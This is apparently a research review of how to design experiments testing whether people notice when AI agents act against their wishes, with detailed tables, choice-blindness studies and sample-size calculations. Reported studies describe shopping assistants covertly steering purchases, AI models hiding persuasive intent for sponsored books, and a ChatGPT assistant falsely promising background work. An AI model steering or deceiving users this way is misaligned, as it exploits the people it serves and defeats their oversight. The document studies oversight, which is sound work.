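Value (θᵢ) and attention (βᵢ) appear only as a product, so if βᵢ is zero, her demonstrations look the same whatever θᵢ is, and the robot can't learn from them how much she values that feature. An accepted 6:40 departure is ambiguous in the same way, because the person who accepted it may not mind the time or may not have noticed it.

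Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which of them the robot is unsure about, and requests more demonstrations. They tested it in simulation and with people using a real robot arm. People gave more informative demonstrations after these explanations than they did with no guidance or after only watching the robot.

A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by telling participants what to value. Suppose the instructions assign a weight of 0.6 to keeping the cup upright and 0.4 to distance from the laptop, but the robot learns weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It then has to choose between two paths.

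| | Upright | Distance | Score with assigned weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Path A** | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| **Path B** | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The robot takes path A, which is 1.2 points worse than path B by the assigned weights. The researcher can calculate this loss exactly, without asking participants anything, and can compare teaching methods by how many points the robot loses after each one. If participants had used their own values, the researcher would first have to estimate their weights, and any mistake in the estimate would look like a failure of teaching.

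This score measures how well a person conveyed an objective to the robot, not whether she would notice the robot departing from it. Someone might teach the weights perfectly and later overlook path A in a list of the robot's movements. To test detection, the researcher would have to show participants path A and ask whether it serves the assigned objective as well as it should.

### Exact scores and missing stakes

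When researchers set the goal and plant the errors in advance, they can show every participant the same mistakes and score responses exactly. This let the third Magentic-UI study compare two interfaces on equal terms with 12 people, although a group that small could reveal only large effects. Real users pursuing their own plans would rarely face the same misaligned action.

Because they assigned goals or preferences, these experiments provide very little evidence about how participants would guard their own interests. The self-chosen tasks in the first Magentic-UI study came closest, but the study's published error counts cover only the assigned tasks. In the other experiments, participants worked with answers, addresses, patients and programs that were part of the experiment rather than their own.

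This could bias the hit rate in either direction. People checking their own affairs might look harder, but they might also be busier or trust an agent that had served them well before. Experiments that secretly replace a participant's choice with an option she rejected can test part of this, because the original choice was her own.

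## Oversight experiments that used participants' own preferences

Psychologists can test whether people notice departures from their own wishes by letting a participant choose between two options, secretly giving her the one she turned down, and seeing whether she objects. Her own choice establishes which option she wanted, so the researchers don't have to write her a profile or ask about her preferences in advance.

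In the flight study, a participant might choose a 9:30 departure for $240 over a 6:40 departure for $160. The agent's confirmation would then show the 6:40 flight, and if she approved it, she would let the agent override a decision she had made a minute earlier.

### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, tried this with photographs of women's faces. They showed 120 people 15 pairs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

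Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. The researchers also used two sets of faces for the swaps. Independent raters scored the similarity of the pairs from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar), and the average was 5.7 for one set and 3.4 for the other.

Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and they were excluded. The other 118 participants showed some sign of noticing 46 of their 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps than those with a time limit, but people given five seconds did not notice significantly more than people given two. Participants noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Even people who had unlimited time and dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

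In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions, then described the swaps and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the swapped photographs. Even counting these later identifications, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some had explained their choice by a feature that only the face they had not chosen had.

People also overestimated their own alertness. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would notice if somebody swapped their choices in an experiment like this one. Travellers surveyed about whether they would spot a wrong booking could therefore be very optimistic.

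Nobody had told the participants to look for swaps. Johansson and colleagues write that if they had presented the experiment as a detection task, most people would have spotted the swaps immediately. Catching one swap also made people suspicious of later ones, so the researchers recalculated the detection rate without the trials that followed a first detection, and it fell further.

### Swapped AI answers

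In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used the method on a task that people do for AI developers. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of answers from an AI model and chose the better answer in each pair. After ten of these choices, they saw a new page with only one answer and were asked why it was better. Four of these ten times, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

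Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 6% to 14%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. For a question about why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

The 9% includes only cases in which a participant wrote that the answer on the page was not the one she had chosen, so criticism of the answer did not count. Two AI models classified the explanations and agreed on every one. In total, 20 people showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who did not object during the task but described the manipulation in a final questionnaire.

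The task also relied heavily on memory. Wu's participants had read two unfamiliar passages once and could not see them side by side again, and they had no use for either answer. By contrast, a traveller who chose a 9:30 flight has only one fact to remember, and she will have to get up early if she does not notice that it was changed to an earlier one.

### Noticing without saying so

Participants who don't mention that a choice was swapped may still have noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and by asking them afterwards which choices had been swapped. One experiment used colour photographs and another used faces. Each participant saw eight swaps in 30 trials and looked at the photograph for five seconds before explaining each choice.

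| | Participants | Swaps per person | Objected at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Johansson and colleagues, faces** | 118 | 3 in 15 trials | 13% |
| **Wu, AI answers** | 50 | 4 in 20 trials | 9% |
| **Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs** | 41 | 8 in 30 trials | 56% |
| **Grassi and colleagues, faces** | 23 | 8 in 30 trials | 60% |

In the experiment with colour photographs, participants later identified 84% of the swaps and wrongly picked out 3% of the other trials. The ten participants who had said nothing during the experiment still identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Other participants had at first assumed that they had pressed the wrong key.

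Participants reported 302 of the 328 swaps, either at the time or afterwards. If those are the swaps they noticed, they noticed 92% and objected to 61% of those, which gives the observed objection rate of 56% across all swaps.

That probably overstates how much participants noticed at the time, because someone who remembers choosing the mountain and later describing the lake can work out afterwards that there was a swap. However, 30 of the 41 mentioned the changes before the researchers had explained anything, which is hard to explain by this kind of hindsight.

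The results of the experiment with faces are more mixed. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, compared with 83% for colour photographs, so they may really have missed many of them. Their pupils widened at swaps they never reported, but this does not prove that they knew what had happened. Another research team had seen the same widening and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues reject that reading, partly because nearly everyone said afterwards that they had noticed the changes. However, people who have just learned about a trick may be reluctant to admit that it fooled them.

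These participants also had more chances to become suspicious than Johansson's. Only 10 of the 41 people in the first experiment (24%) objected to their first swap, and objections became more common with each later swap. The number of swaps may explain part of the difference between 13% and 56%.

If a traveller notices that she has been wrongly booked on the early 6:40 flight but does not object, the mistake remains. A clearer log would not help her, because she has already seen the mistake, but an easier way to object might. People may stay silent for different reasons outside the laboratory, where few would assume that a wrong ticket was part of an experiment.

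### Whether weak preferences explain the misses

Many of these choices were close, and a participant who barely prefers one face may not mind getting the other. Some participants in the pupil experiments said so, and one described a choice as "a 50:50 decision". In Wu's experiment, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This could mean many pairs of answers were about equally good.

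People object more often when they are more confident in their choice. Each extra point on a nine-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of an objection by 1.48 in the experiment with colour photographs and by 1.73 in the one with faces. With faces, people also objected less often when earlier raters had found the two women about equally attractive. Johansson and colleagues found no effect of similarity, but their raters had judged how alike the faces looked, which is a poor measure of how strongly anyone would prefer one of them. Wu tested the strength of preferences only in AI models acting as judges. These models were more likely to accept a false report of their choice when they had originally picked the answer that human annotators rejected.

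Grassi and colleagues also review experiments on things people know or care about. Children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps. Adults caught almost all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. Wu cites experiments on moral attitudes in which people caught between a third and a half of the changes.

In the experiment with colour photographs, half of the participants believed that good choices would improve their chances in a raffle for €50 vouchers. This incentive made no detectable difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. These participants were also guessing which photograph other people had rated higher, so the raffle rewarded accurate guesses and gave them no reason to care which picture they ended up with.

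Weak preferences therefore explain some of the misses, and they also make it harder to decide which swaps participants should have caught. If a traveller would be equally happy with a 9:30 and a 9:45 departure, swapping them does not go against her wishes, and her silence is not a failure of oversight. The hit rate then depends on how many of the swaps are between near-equal options. Suppose people object to 70% of swaps that matter to them and 10% of swaps between near-equals. The hit rate would be 40% in a study with equal numbers of each, but 22% in one where four-fifths of the swaps were between near-equals. To tell the two kinds of swap apart, the researcher could ask participants beforehand how much they would pay to keep their chosen flight.

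Asking participants for their preferences after the swap would be less reliable, because the swap could change them. Wu cites experiments in which people later favoured a face they had been given in place of the one they chose, or changed how they intended to vote after researchers secretly altered their answers to political questions.

The method is also limited as a test of oversight because participants always have an explicit choice to compare with the outcome, whereas agents often make decisions the user hasn't considered. For example, a traveller who asks only for "a flight to Amsterdam on Tuesday" hasn't chosen a departure time to compare with the agent's booking.

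### Shopping assistants that steer their users

An AI can also influence a choice before the person makes it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people discussed two products with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4. The assistant asked about their preferences and steered them towards one product. The researchers varied which product this was and estimated that about 36% of participants would have made the opposite choice if the assistant had steered them the other way.

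Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants noticed the steering. It still had a significant effect on them, though smaller than on those who did not notice. The purchase was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing the wrong product. Because the assistant steered everyone, Werner and colleagues could not measure how many people would have suspected a neutral assistant.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a real e-book from a large catalogue. Each person could then keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked these books higher. Others talked to one of five AI models, which either placed sponsored books first in a neutral list or tried to persuade people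 to choose them.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. They scored each participant by the share of the named books that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who reported no bias.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| **Search page, sponsored books ranked higher** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
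| **Chat, sponsored books listed first** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| **Chat with persuasion** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chat with persuasion that the AI tried to hide** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people in the plain persuasion group reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the AI tried to hide its intentions. Those who reported bias were usually right about which books the AI had favoured. The published figures imply that roughly 12% of people using the search page reported bias, though most of them named the wrong books. Some of the 22.3% may therefore have been generally suspicious and would have reported bias anyway.

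Even in the group with labels and a warning, the average score was only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought of openly labelled promotion as bias. If so, some of them noticed the labels but answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, some participants would have wanted them anyway, so a sponsored book was not necessarily misaligned with a participant's preferences. Comparing the persuasion group with people who saw a neutral list in the same chat suggests that persuasion changed the choices of at least 34% of people, but the comparison can't identify which people. The detection score therefore measures whether people noticed the promotion, and someone who missed it could still have ended up with a book they liked.

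When participants chose between their book and a dollar, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and persuasion made no significant difference. The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. These people seem to have objected once they knew what the AI had done, although some may have liked the book and disliked being manipulated.

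The stakes were real but small. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so they had little reason to watch the assistant closely. A traveller who could lose a night's sleep or $80 has more reason to do so.

### Values measured by questionnaire

A researcher could measure people's general values and use them to predict what each person would want, instead of asking about particular choices. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a standard 21-item questionnaire on values such as achievement, security and benevolence (care for the people close to you). They then presented eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted. In one, the participant had to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work.

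Participants each read replies from three AI advisors, which the researchers had matched to their own questionnaire scores. Someone who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement saw the following three replies to the birthday dilemma.

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches decision and reasons** | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care |
| **Matches decision only** | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation |
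| **Matches reasons only** | Stay at home and prepare | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself |

When participants said which advisor they would want to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that matched their reasons but not their decision, 31% to the one that matched both, and 29% to the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people who seek advice may want to hear an alternative to their own view if it appeals to values they share.

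The questionnaire may also have predicted some decisions wrongly. The researchers treated the option that fitted a participant's higher-scoring value as her preferred decision, but did not check this against her own verdict on the dilemma. Someone can care more about friends than success and still stay at home before the most important presentation of the year. For her, the advisor that was supposed to match only her reasons would have matched her decision too. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the scores need not match the decisions people would make.

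The main problem with using a questionnaire as the answer key in a detection study is that a score describes what a person cares about across many situations, whereas a verdict on an action also depends on details such as how close a friend is or how much money an early flight saves. If a key based on these scores labels every 6:40 departure as misaligned for travellers who rate comfort above thrift, the study will count a miss when one of them happily accepts the flight to save $80. Such errors would fall mainly on the cases where the person's values conflict most, rather than at random.

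The advisor experiment measured which AI people would choose and how much they would trust it. In later tasks, participants could decline to use any advisor, and they did so 12% of the time when the advisor would only give advice and 38% of the time when it would act for them. Participants did not have to notice when an advisor had departed from their wishes, so the 40% figure does not measure how well people detect misaligned actions.

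### Predicting what an AI will choose

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) measured preferences through choices that affected what people earned. The 300 participants made nine decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing with strangers and playing simple games. The participants then predicted the average choice GPT-4o had made when asked to decide for a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer.

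Participants expected the AI to behave much like people. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, they gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. He and colleagues score the accuracy of such predictions on a scale where 0 means that the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 means that it equals the AI's choice. The score here is (32 − 27)/(49 − 27), or about 0.2. Scores for all nine decisions were between 0.08 and 0.20.

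People also expected the AI to share their own tastes. For each extra token a participant gave to the stranger, her prediction for the AI rose by about a third of a token. Participants' own generosity should have made no difference, because everyone was predicting the same number and the AI knew nothing about them. The pattern also appeared in a sharing problem that participants had not faced, which suggests that they were not just repeating remembered answers. Experience with AI did not noticeably reduce the pattern.

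These results concern what people expect before they see what the AI has done. Someone who expects an agent to share her dislike of early flights may delegate the booking and never look at it. But if she does look, a 6:40 a.m. departure might be easier to notice because it surprises her. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because participants never reviewed the AI's choices.

A small addition would turn this experiment into a detection study, because the researcher already has each participant's own decision, made with money at stake. The researcher could show a participant who gave away 10 tokens that the AI had given away 49 on the participant's behalf, hide that transaction among others, and see whether the participant objected before the payment went through.

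### Permission to share personal data

In other experiments, participants state their own preferences but the researchers supply the answer key. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants selected the data they thought the assistant needed for various tasks, then decided which data it could share. In a quarter of the 20 permission questions, the request included data the task did not require. Every question carried a warning that this might happen.

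| | Allowed sharing |
|---|---|
| **Necessary data that the participant thought necessary** | 89% |
| **Unnecessary data that the participant thought necessary** | 78% |
| **Unnecessary data that the participant recognised as unnecessary** | 38% |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that many of the mistakes were about facts rather than preferences. People who wrongly believed that an airline needed their passport number for a domestic flight might have refused to share it if they had known it wasn't required. An oversight tool could help them by stating which data a task requires, without any information about their privacy preferences.

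The remaining 38% is harder to interpret. Wu, Yang and colleagues count any sharing of unnecessary data as giving too much permission, but some people may not mind sharing it. Participants let the assistant share the name of an online workspace in 89% of the cases where it was not needed, and few would have suffered if the name had become known. The researchers also count withholding data that a task needs as a mistake. Participants withheld social security numbers in this way 46% of the time, but someone who would rather give up the service than reveal the number has made no mistake by their own standards.

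The situations were invented, so nobody's data was at risk. The study is therefore better evidence about which permissions people say they would give than about how carefully they would check a real agent's requests. A follow-up question after each answer, such as "Would you mind if the assistant shared this even though the task doesn't need it?", would have distinguished participants who didn't mind unnecessary sharing from those who allowed it by mistake.

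### Failures in ordinary conversations

People who use an AI for their own purposes have real preferences and something to lose. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looked for failures in ChatGPT conversations whose users had allowed the company to improve its models with their data. AI judges searched for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether the assistant had caused this. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for its models.

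The judges found some problems that the users did not seem to have noticed. Users discovered other problems too late. One person asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request was ambiguous, and the assistant wrote code that removed entire rows. The user realised this only after running the code and losing the data. Another user waited for hours because the assistant had promised to work in the background, which it could not do.

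Sheahan does not report how often users failed to notice the problem, and the method could not easily measure this. It starts with conversations in which users became unhappy, so it tends to miss users who stayed content because they never noticed the problem. To estimate how many such users there are, OpenAI would also need to check a random sample of conversations in which users did not become unhappy.

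The judges also compared the assistant's behaviour mainly with OpenAI's rules, which can differ from what the user wanted. In one conversation, the assistant broke a rule that protects other people by helping a user who was trying to make a girl cry, but it was doing what the user had asked. To learn whether users fail to notice when the assistant departs from their wishes, OpenAI would have to show them the suspected failures and ask.

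### Low detection in studies with assigned preferences

People let through 87% of swaps of a face they had just chosen and 91% of swaps between AI answers they had just compared, so a low detection rate is not in itself a sign that assigned preferences made a study artificial. If participants in a flight study with a written profile caught only 15% of early departures, for example, they would not necessarily have missed the others because they had no personal interest in the profile.

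The instructions participants receive may matter more than whether their preferences are assigned or genuine. When Li and colleagues assigned people jobs to do with a compromised agent and gave them only an opening notice, 8.6% reported a possible problem. Wu's participants caught 9% of swaps, a similar rate, although one figure comes from a question asked afterwards and the other from unprompted objections. In both experiments, people were busy with another task and nobody had asked them to look for problems.

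The source of the preferences may still make a difference. Most people care much less about faces and one-dollar books than about their sleep or savings, and children noticed most swaps of their favourite chocolate. A traveller who hates early flights might likewise notice a 6:40 departure, while a participant who has only read about such a traveller might miss it.

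## Comparing tools and testing the two designs against each other

Even if assigning preferences makes the detection rates wrong, a comparison between tools could still be valid if the distortion affects the action log and the summary equally. A researcher might expect this because every participant worked from the same profile. The table gives hit rates for one case in which she would be right and one in which she would be wrong.

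| | Action log | Summary | Tool effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own preferences** | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| **Assigned preferences, equal shift** | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| **Assigned preferences, unequal shift** | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

With the unequal shift, the assigned study makes the summary look two and a half times as useful as it is. Statisticians call this an interaction because the size of the tool effect depends on whose preferences people apply. The summary still ranks first, but a developer also needs the size of the effect to decide whether the summary is worth the time it takes users to read.

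Two shifts can be equal in hit rates but not in d′, so the researcher should choose her scale before she sees the results.

### How a summary can help people with a profile more

An unequal shift is likely if the summary restates the user's requirements. Suppose travellers judging by their own wishes catch 40% of bad bookings with the log. Participants with a profile would do equally well if they always remembered it, but in a quarter of their judgements they forget it and accept the booking, so they catch only 0.75 × 40%, or 30%.

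The summary lists the requirements, so nobody has to remember them, and both groups catch 55% of the bookings that violate a listed requirement. In the assigned study, all bad bookings are of this kind. But a fifth of the bookings that real travellers would refuse go against a wish that is not on the list, such as avoiding an airline that once lost their luggage. The summary leaves out most of the details relevant to these wishes, so travellers catch only 30% of these bookings. Their overall hit rate is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30%, or 50%.

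The assigned study overstates the tool effect by 15 points, based on the first and last rows of the table. Ten of those points come from participants forgetting the profile when they use the log, and five from the profile covering every violation.

People sometimes need reminding of their own preferences too. Wu and colleagues began their experiment on data permissions by asking participants about their privacy concerns, so that their later choices would better reflect how much they cared about privacy. A summary could also remind a busy traveller that she hates early starts. The study with assigned preferences is biased only to the extent that the reminder helps its participants more than it would help the traveller.

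### Generalising the size or only the direction

Political scientists distinguish between generalising the size of an effect beyond the original experiment and generalising only its sign (positive or negative). Ranking two tools requires only the sign of the difference between them.

Generalising the sign takes a weaker assumption. The researcher runs several versions of the experiment and assumes that the effect in the setting she cares about lies somewhere between the smallest and largest effects in those versions. If the effect is positive in all of them, it must also be positive there. She doesn't have to correct for running several tests if she requires a significant result in every version.

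For example, she could test the summary with the profile hidden, with the profile on the screen, and with payment for correct judgements. Even if the summary raised the hit rate by 25, 15 and 12 points, it might not help real travellers, because the profile covers every violation in all three versions. In the example above, the summary's benefit to real travellers would disappear if 60% of the bookings they would refuse violated unlisted wishes, and above 60% the log would be better. The true effect would then lie outside the 12-to-25-point range she had measured, and running more versions with the same kind of profile would not reveal this.

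### Evidence from search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have tested a similar defence for decades. They ask people to judge which documents are relevant to a query, then score search systems against those judgements. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that different people's judgements differed substantially but produced very similar rankings of systems.

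*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer systems and 43 queries from a widely used test. Eight researchers judged the documents again, with two judging each query. The test did not describe what the person searching had wanted, so the judges had to imagine it. For a query about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) caused by cerebral palsy, one judge imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. Another imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms, and rejected nearly every document.

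The new judges' grades matched the original ones little more often than they would by chance, and systems generally scored lower with the new answer keys. Yet the rankings changed little, as the defence predicts. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings averaged 0.88. This measure is the share of pairs of systems that stay in the same order minus the share that swap, so about 6% of pairs swapped on average.

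Systems that used large language models, or had learned from them, changed rank the most. Some comparisons between these and other neural systems often reversed even when the gap in scores was large. Parry and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned newer systems to the opinions of the original judges. A team that refines an oversight tool over several rounds of testing with one travel profile could likewise end up with a tool that works unusually well for that profile.

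The high correlation in the search results is also weaker evidence about oversight tools than it seems. Parry and colleagues ranked dozens of systems, and many differed so much in quality that their order was hard to reverse. An oversight study may compare only two similar tools, whose order is easier to reverse. Changing the judge also altered the answer key but not what the search systems did. An oversight tool's performance depends on the person using it, so a participant who forgets the assigned profile changes the performance that the researcher is trying to measure.

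### Judging your own searches and other people's

*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) came closer to comparing genuine and assigned preferences. Paid assessors contributed 23,530 queries from their own Google histories. In each of six experiments, a query's contributor and five randomly chosen assessors saw two sets of ten results side by side and said which set they would prefer if they had issued the query. The researchers did not tell the assessors which queries were their own.

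In five experiments, the researchers knew which set was better on average, because they had made the other by degrading Google's results. The table shows how many assessors a study would need to show that people preferred the better set.

| Better set compared with worse set | Query owners | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Results 12–20 or results 42–50, each below the top result** | 19 | 24 |
| **Top ten, or the same ten with two pairs swapped** | 191 | 322 |
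| **Top ten, or results 11 and 12 moved near the top** | 60 | 60 |
| **Results 12–20 below the top result, or the same with result 21 moved up** | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| **Results for the full query, or with its third word removed** | 24 | 43 |

Owners and other people both preferred the better set in all five experiments. Owners' preference was significantly stronger than other people's in three of the experiments and about as strong in the one in the third row of the table. An oversight study of genuine preferences might similarly need fewer participants if people with a real interest in the outcome responded more strongly to the difference between tools. Errors in the study's answer key would increase the number needed.

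The sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Other people judged the change fairly negatively, while owners were roughly neutral, which was closer to how users responded in live traffic. Chouldechova and Mease could not publish the details of the change, and they chose it partly because earlier evaluations had given contradictory results, so it isn't evidence that such disagreements are common. But it was the only one of the six experiments in which the better version wasn't already known, which is when a company is most likely to run an experiment.

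Several things could have affected the gap. Besides caring more about the results, owners probably knew more about their topics. The other assessors saw only the query, and a profile explaining what the owner wanted might have helped them. The analysis covered only the 39% to 55% of queries for which the owner and at least one other person had responded. The contributed queries also had about half the normal rate of spelling mistakes.

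### A benefit that disappeared in a more realistic experiment

A change in set-up can also remove a tool's effect entirely. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) revisited an earlier experiment in which three professional analysts looked for fraudulent card payments. The analysts saw an AI model's fraud score, sometimes with an explanation. The earlier researchers had concluded that explanations improved accuracy.

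The new experiment used the same analysts, the same retailer and the same three explanation methods. But 15% of the transactions were fraudulent instead of 50%, as in the analysts' normal work. Analysts could refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and the researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions as well as accuracy.

This time, the explanations did not help. Analysts lost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the three types of explanation slowed analysts down by about 15 seconds per transaction. Even so, analysts were more confident in their decisions with explanations.

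The choice of measure also mattered for the fraud score. The score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, mainly by reducing false alarms. Lost revenue hardly changed, because the hit rate stayed at about 49% and missed fraud was the more expensive mistake.

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several features at once, so their results can't show which one removed the benefit. The earlier finding may also have been partly due to chance, since it came from fewer transactions. Neither experiment varied whose preferences the analysts applied, because whether a payment is fraudulent is a matter of fact. These results are a reason to test the assumption that tool effects carry over between study designs, but not evidence that assigned preferences in particular would make it fail.

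### A matched experiment

No published oversight experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to judge by their own preferences or by someone else's. Comparing separate studies would not isolate the effect of whose preferences people use, because any difference in results could come from the studies' participants, bookings or instructions. Slough and Tyson argue in *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication* that two studies must have essentially the same design before researchers can use them to assess external validity.

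Researchers could run both conditions in one experiment by pairing participants. Suppose Mei and Daniel both answer the same travel questionnaire a week before the review, and the researcher then picks one at random, say Mei. She judges a series of bookings by her own wishes. Daniel receives a profile written from her answers and judges the same bookings on her behalf, using the same tool. The researcher scores both against Mei's answers. Because everyone completes the questionnaire and the researcher assigns the roles at random, the two groups should differ only in whose preferences they apply.

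The researcher would also randomly vary the tool and whether the profile stays on the screen. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a research network on governance and politics, recommends randomising a condition that may change an effect, independently of the main treatment, if the budget allows. The table shows what would happen if forgetting were the only reason the summary helped Daniel's group more. Each cell gives the hit rate with the log and then with the summary, counting only violations of wishes in the profile.

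| | Profile hidden | Profile on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Own preferences (Mei's group)** | 40% → 55% | 40% → 55% |
| **Assigned preferences (Daniel's group)** | 30% → 55% | 40% → 55% |

The tool effect is ten points larger for Daniel's group when the profile is hidden, and the same for both groups when the profile is on the screen. If his group's hit rate with the log stayed at 30% with the profile in view, forgetting could not explain it. He might instead care less about Mei's trip than she does, or know less about what makes a flight unpleasant for her.

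This comparison leaves out unwritten wishes. To study them, the researcher could omit some of Mei's questionnaire answers from the profile and include bookings that violate those answers. Daniel could catch these bookings only by guessing what Mei would want or by applying his own taste. The difference between Mei's and Daniel's hit rates on these bookings would show how much an incomplete profile lowers the hit rate.

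### Keeping the comparison fair

Mistakes in the questionnaire would favour Daniel. If Mei ticks the wrong box about early flights, the mistake enters both the answer key and his profile, so he will agree with the key when he follows the profile, and she will disagree with it when she follows her real wishes. Suppose that half of the bookings are misaligned, that the key is wrong 10% of the time, and that each of them has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10% when judged by the standard they are following. Daniel's observed hit rate would be 50%, but Mei's would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%, or 46%.

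The measured tool effect would be less distorted. If the summary raised both true hit rates by ten points, the observed rise would be ten points for Daniel and nine for Mei. By asking the questions twice before the review, the researcher could estimate the error rate and report separate results for bookings for which Mei gave the same answers both times.

Comprehension checks can introduce a different bias. If the researcher quizzes Daniel's group on the profile and drops everyone who fails, she will compare the most careful members of Daniel's group with all of Mei's. She should base the main result on everyone she randomised and use the quiz to help explain it. She could also quiz Mei's group on their recorded answers, preferably after the review so that the quiz doesn't remind them.

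Payment is harder to equalise. If Mei earned money for agreeing with her earlier answers, she would have a reason to recall the questionnaire rather than decide what she wants. The researcher could instead carry out one randomly chosen decision from each pair, so that Mei receives either a real ticket or the alternative. Daniel's decisions would then affect Mei but not him, much as an assistant's decisions affect the boss. To find out whether stakes explain the remaining gap, the researcher could use an induced-value schedule to pay half of Daniel's group according to what Mei would gain or lose.

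### How many people the test needs

To compare hit rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in a test at the 5% level, the researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group, if each person judges one misaligned booking. The table applies the same reasoning to other questions, assuming hit rates near 50%.

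| What the researcher wants to show | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **A hit rate of 60% is higher than one of 50%** | 385 | 770 |
| **The tool effect differs by 10 points between own and assigned preferences** | 785 | 3,140 |
| **Two hit rates are within 5 points of each other** | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| **Two tool effects are within 5 points of each other** | 3,400 | 13,700 |

Detecting an interaction takes more people because it is a difference between two differences, so chance variation in all four groups adds to the uncertainty. Detecting the 15-point interaction in the opening example would take about 330 people per group. But testing whether an interaction disappears when the profile is on the screen involves all eight groups of the matched experiment. If the interaction changes by ten points, as in the table for Mei and Daniel, the test needs about 1,570 people per group, or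 12,560 altogether.

The last two rows of the table matter because the usual defence of assigned preferences is that they give the same results as genuine ones. *Experimental components for the evaluation of interactive information retrieval systems* compares how people search for information they really need with how they search in invented scenarios. It argues that if there is no difference, researchers can substitute the invented needs for real ones. However, a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. To defend the substitution, a researcher has to choose the largest difference she would tolerate and show that the true one is smaller. The figures in the last two rows assume that the true difference is zero, and she would need even more people if it were slightly larger.

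Having each person judge several bookings reduces the number of people, but not in proportion, because one person's responses tend to be alike. The researcher multiplies the required number of judgements by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of misaligned bookings each person judges and ρ measures how similar one person's responses are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If m is 20 and ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8. Instead of 785 judgements per group, the study needs 3,768, which 189 people can provide. Doubling m to 40 would lower this only to 173 people, and no number of bookings could bring it below 157.

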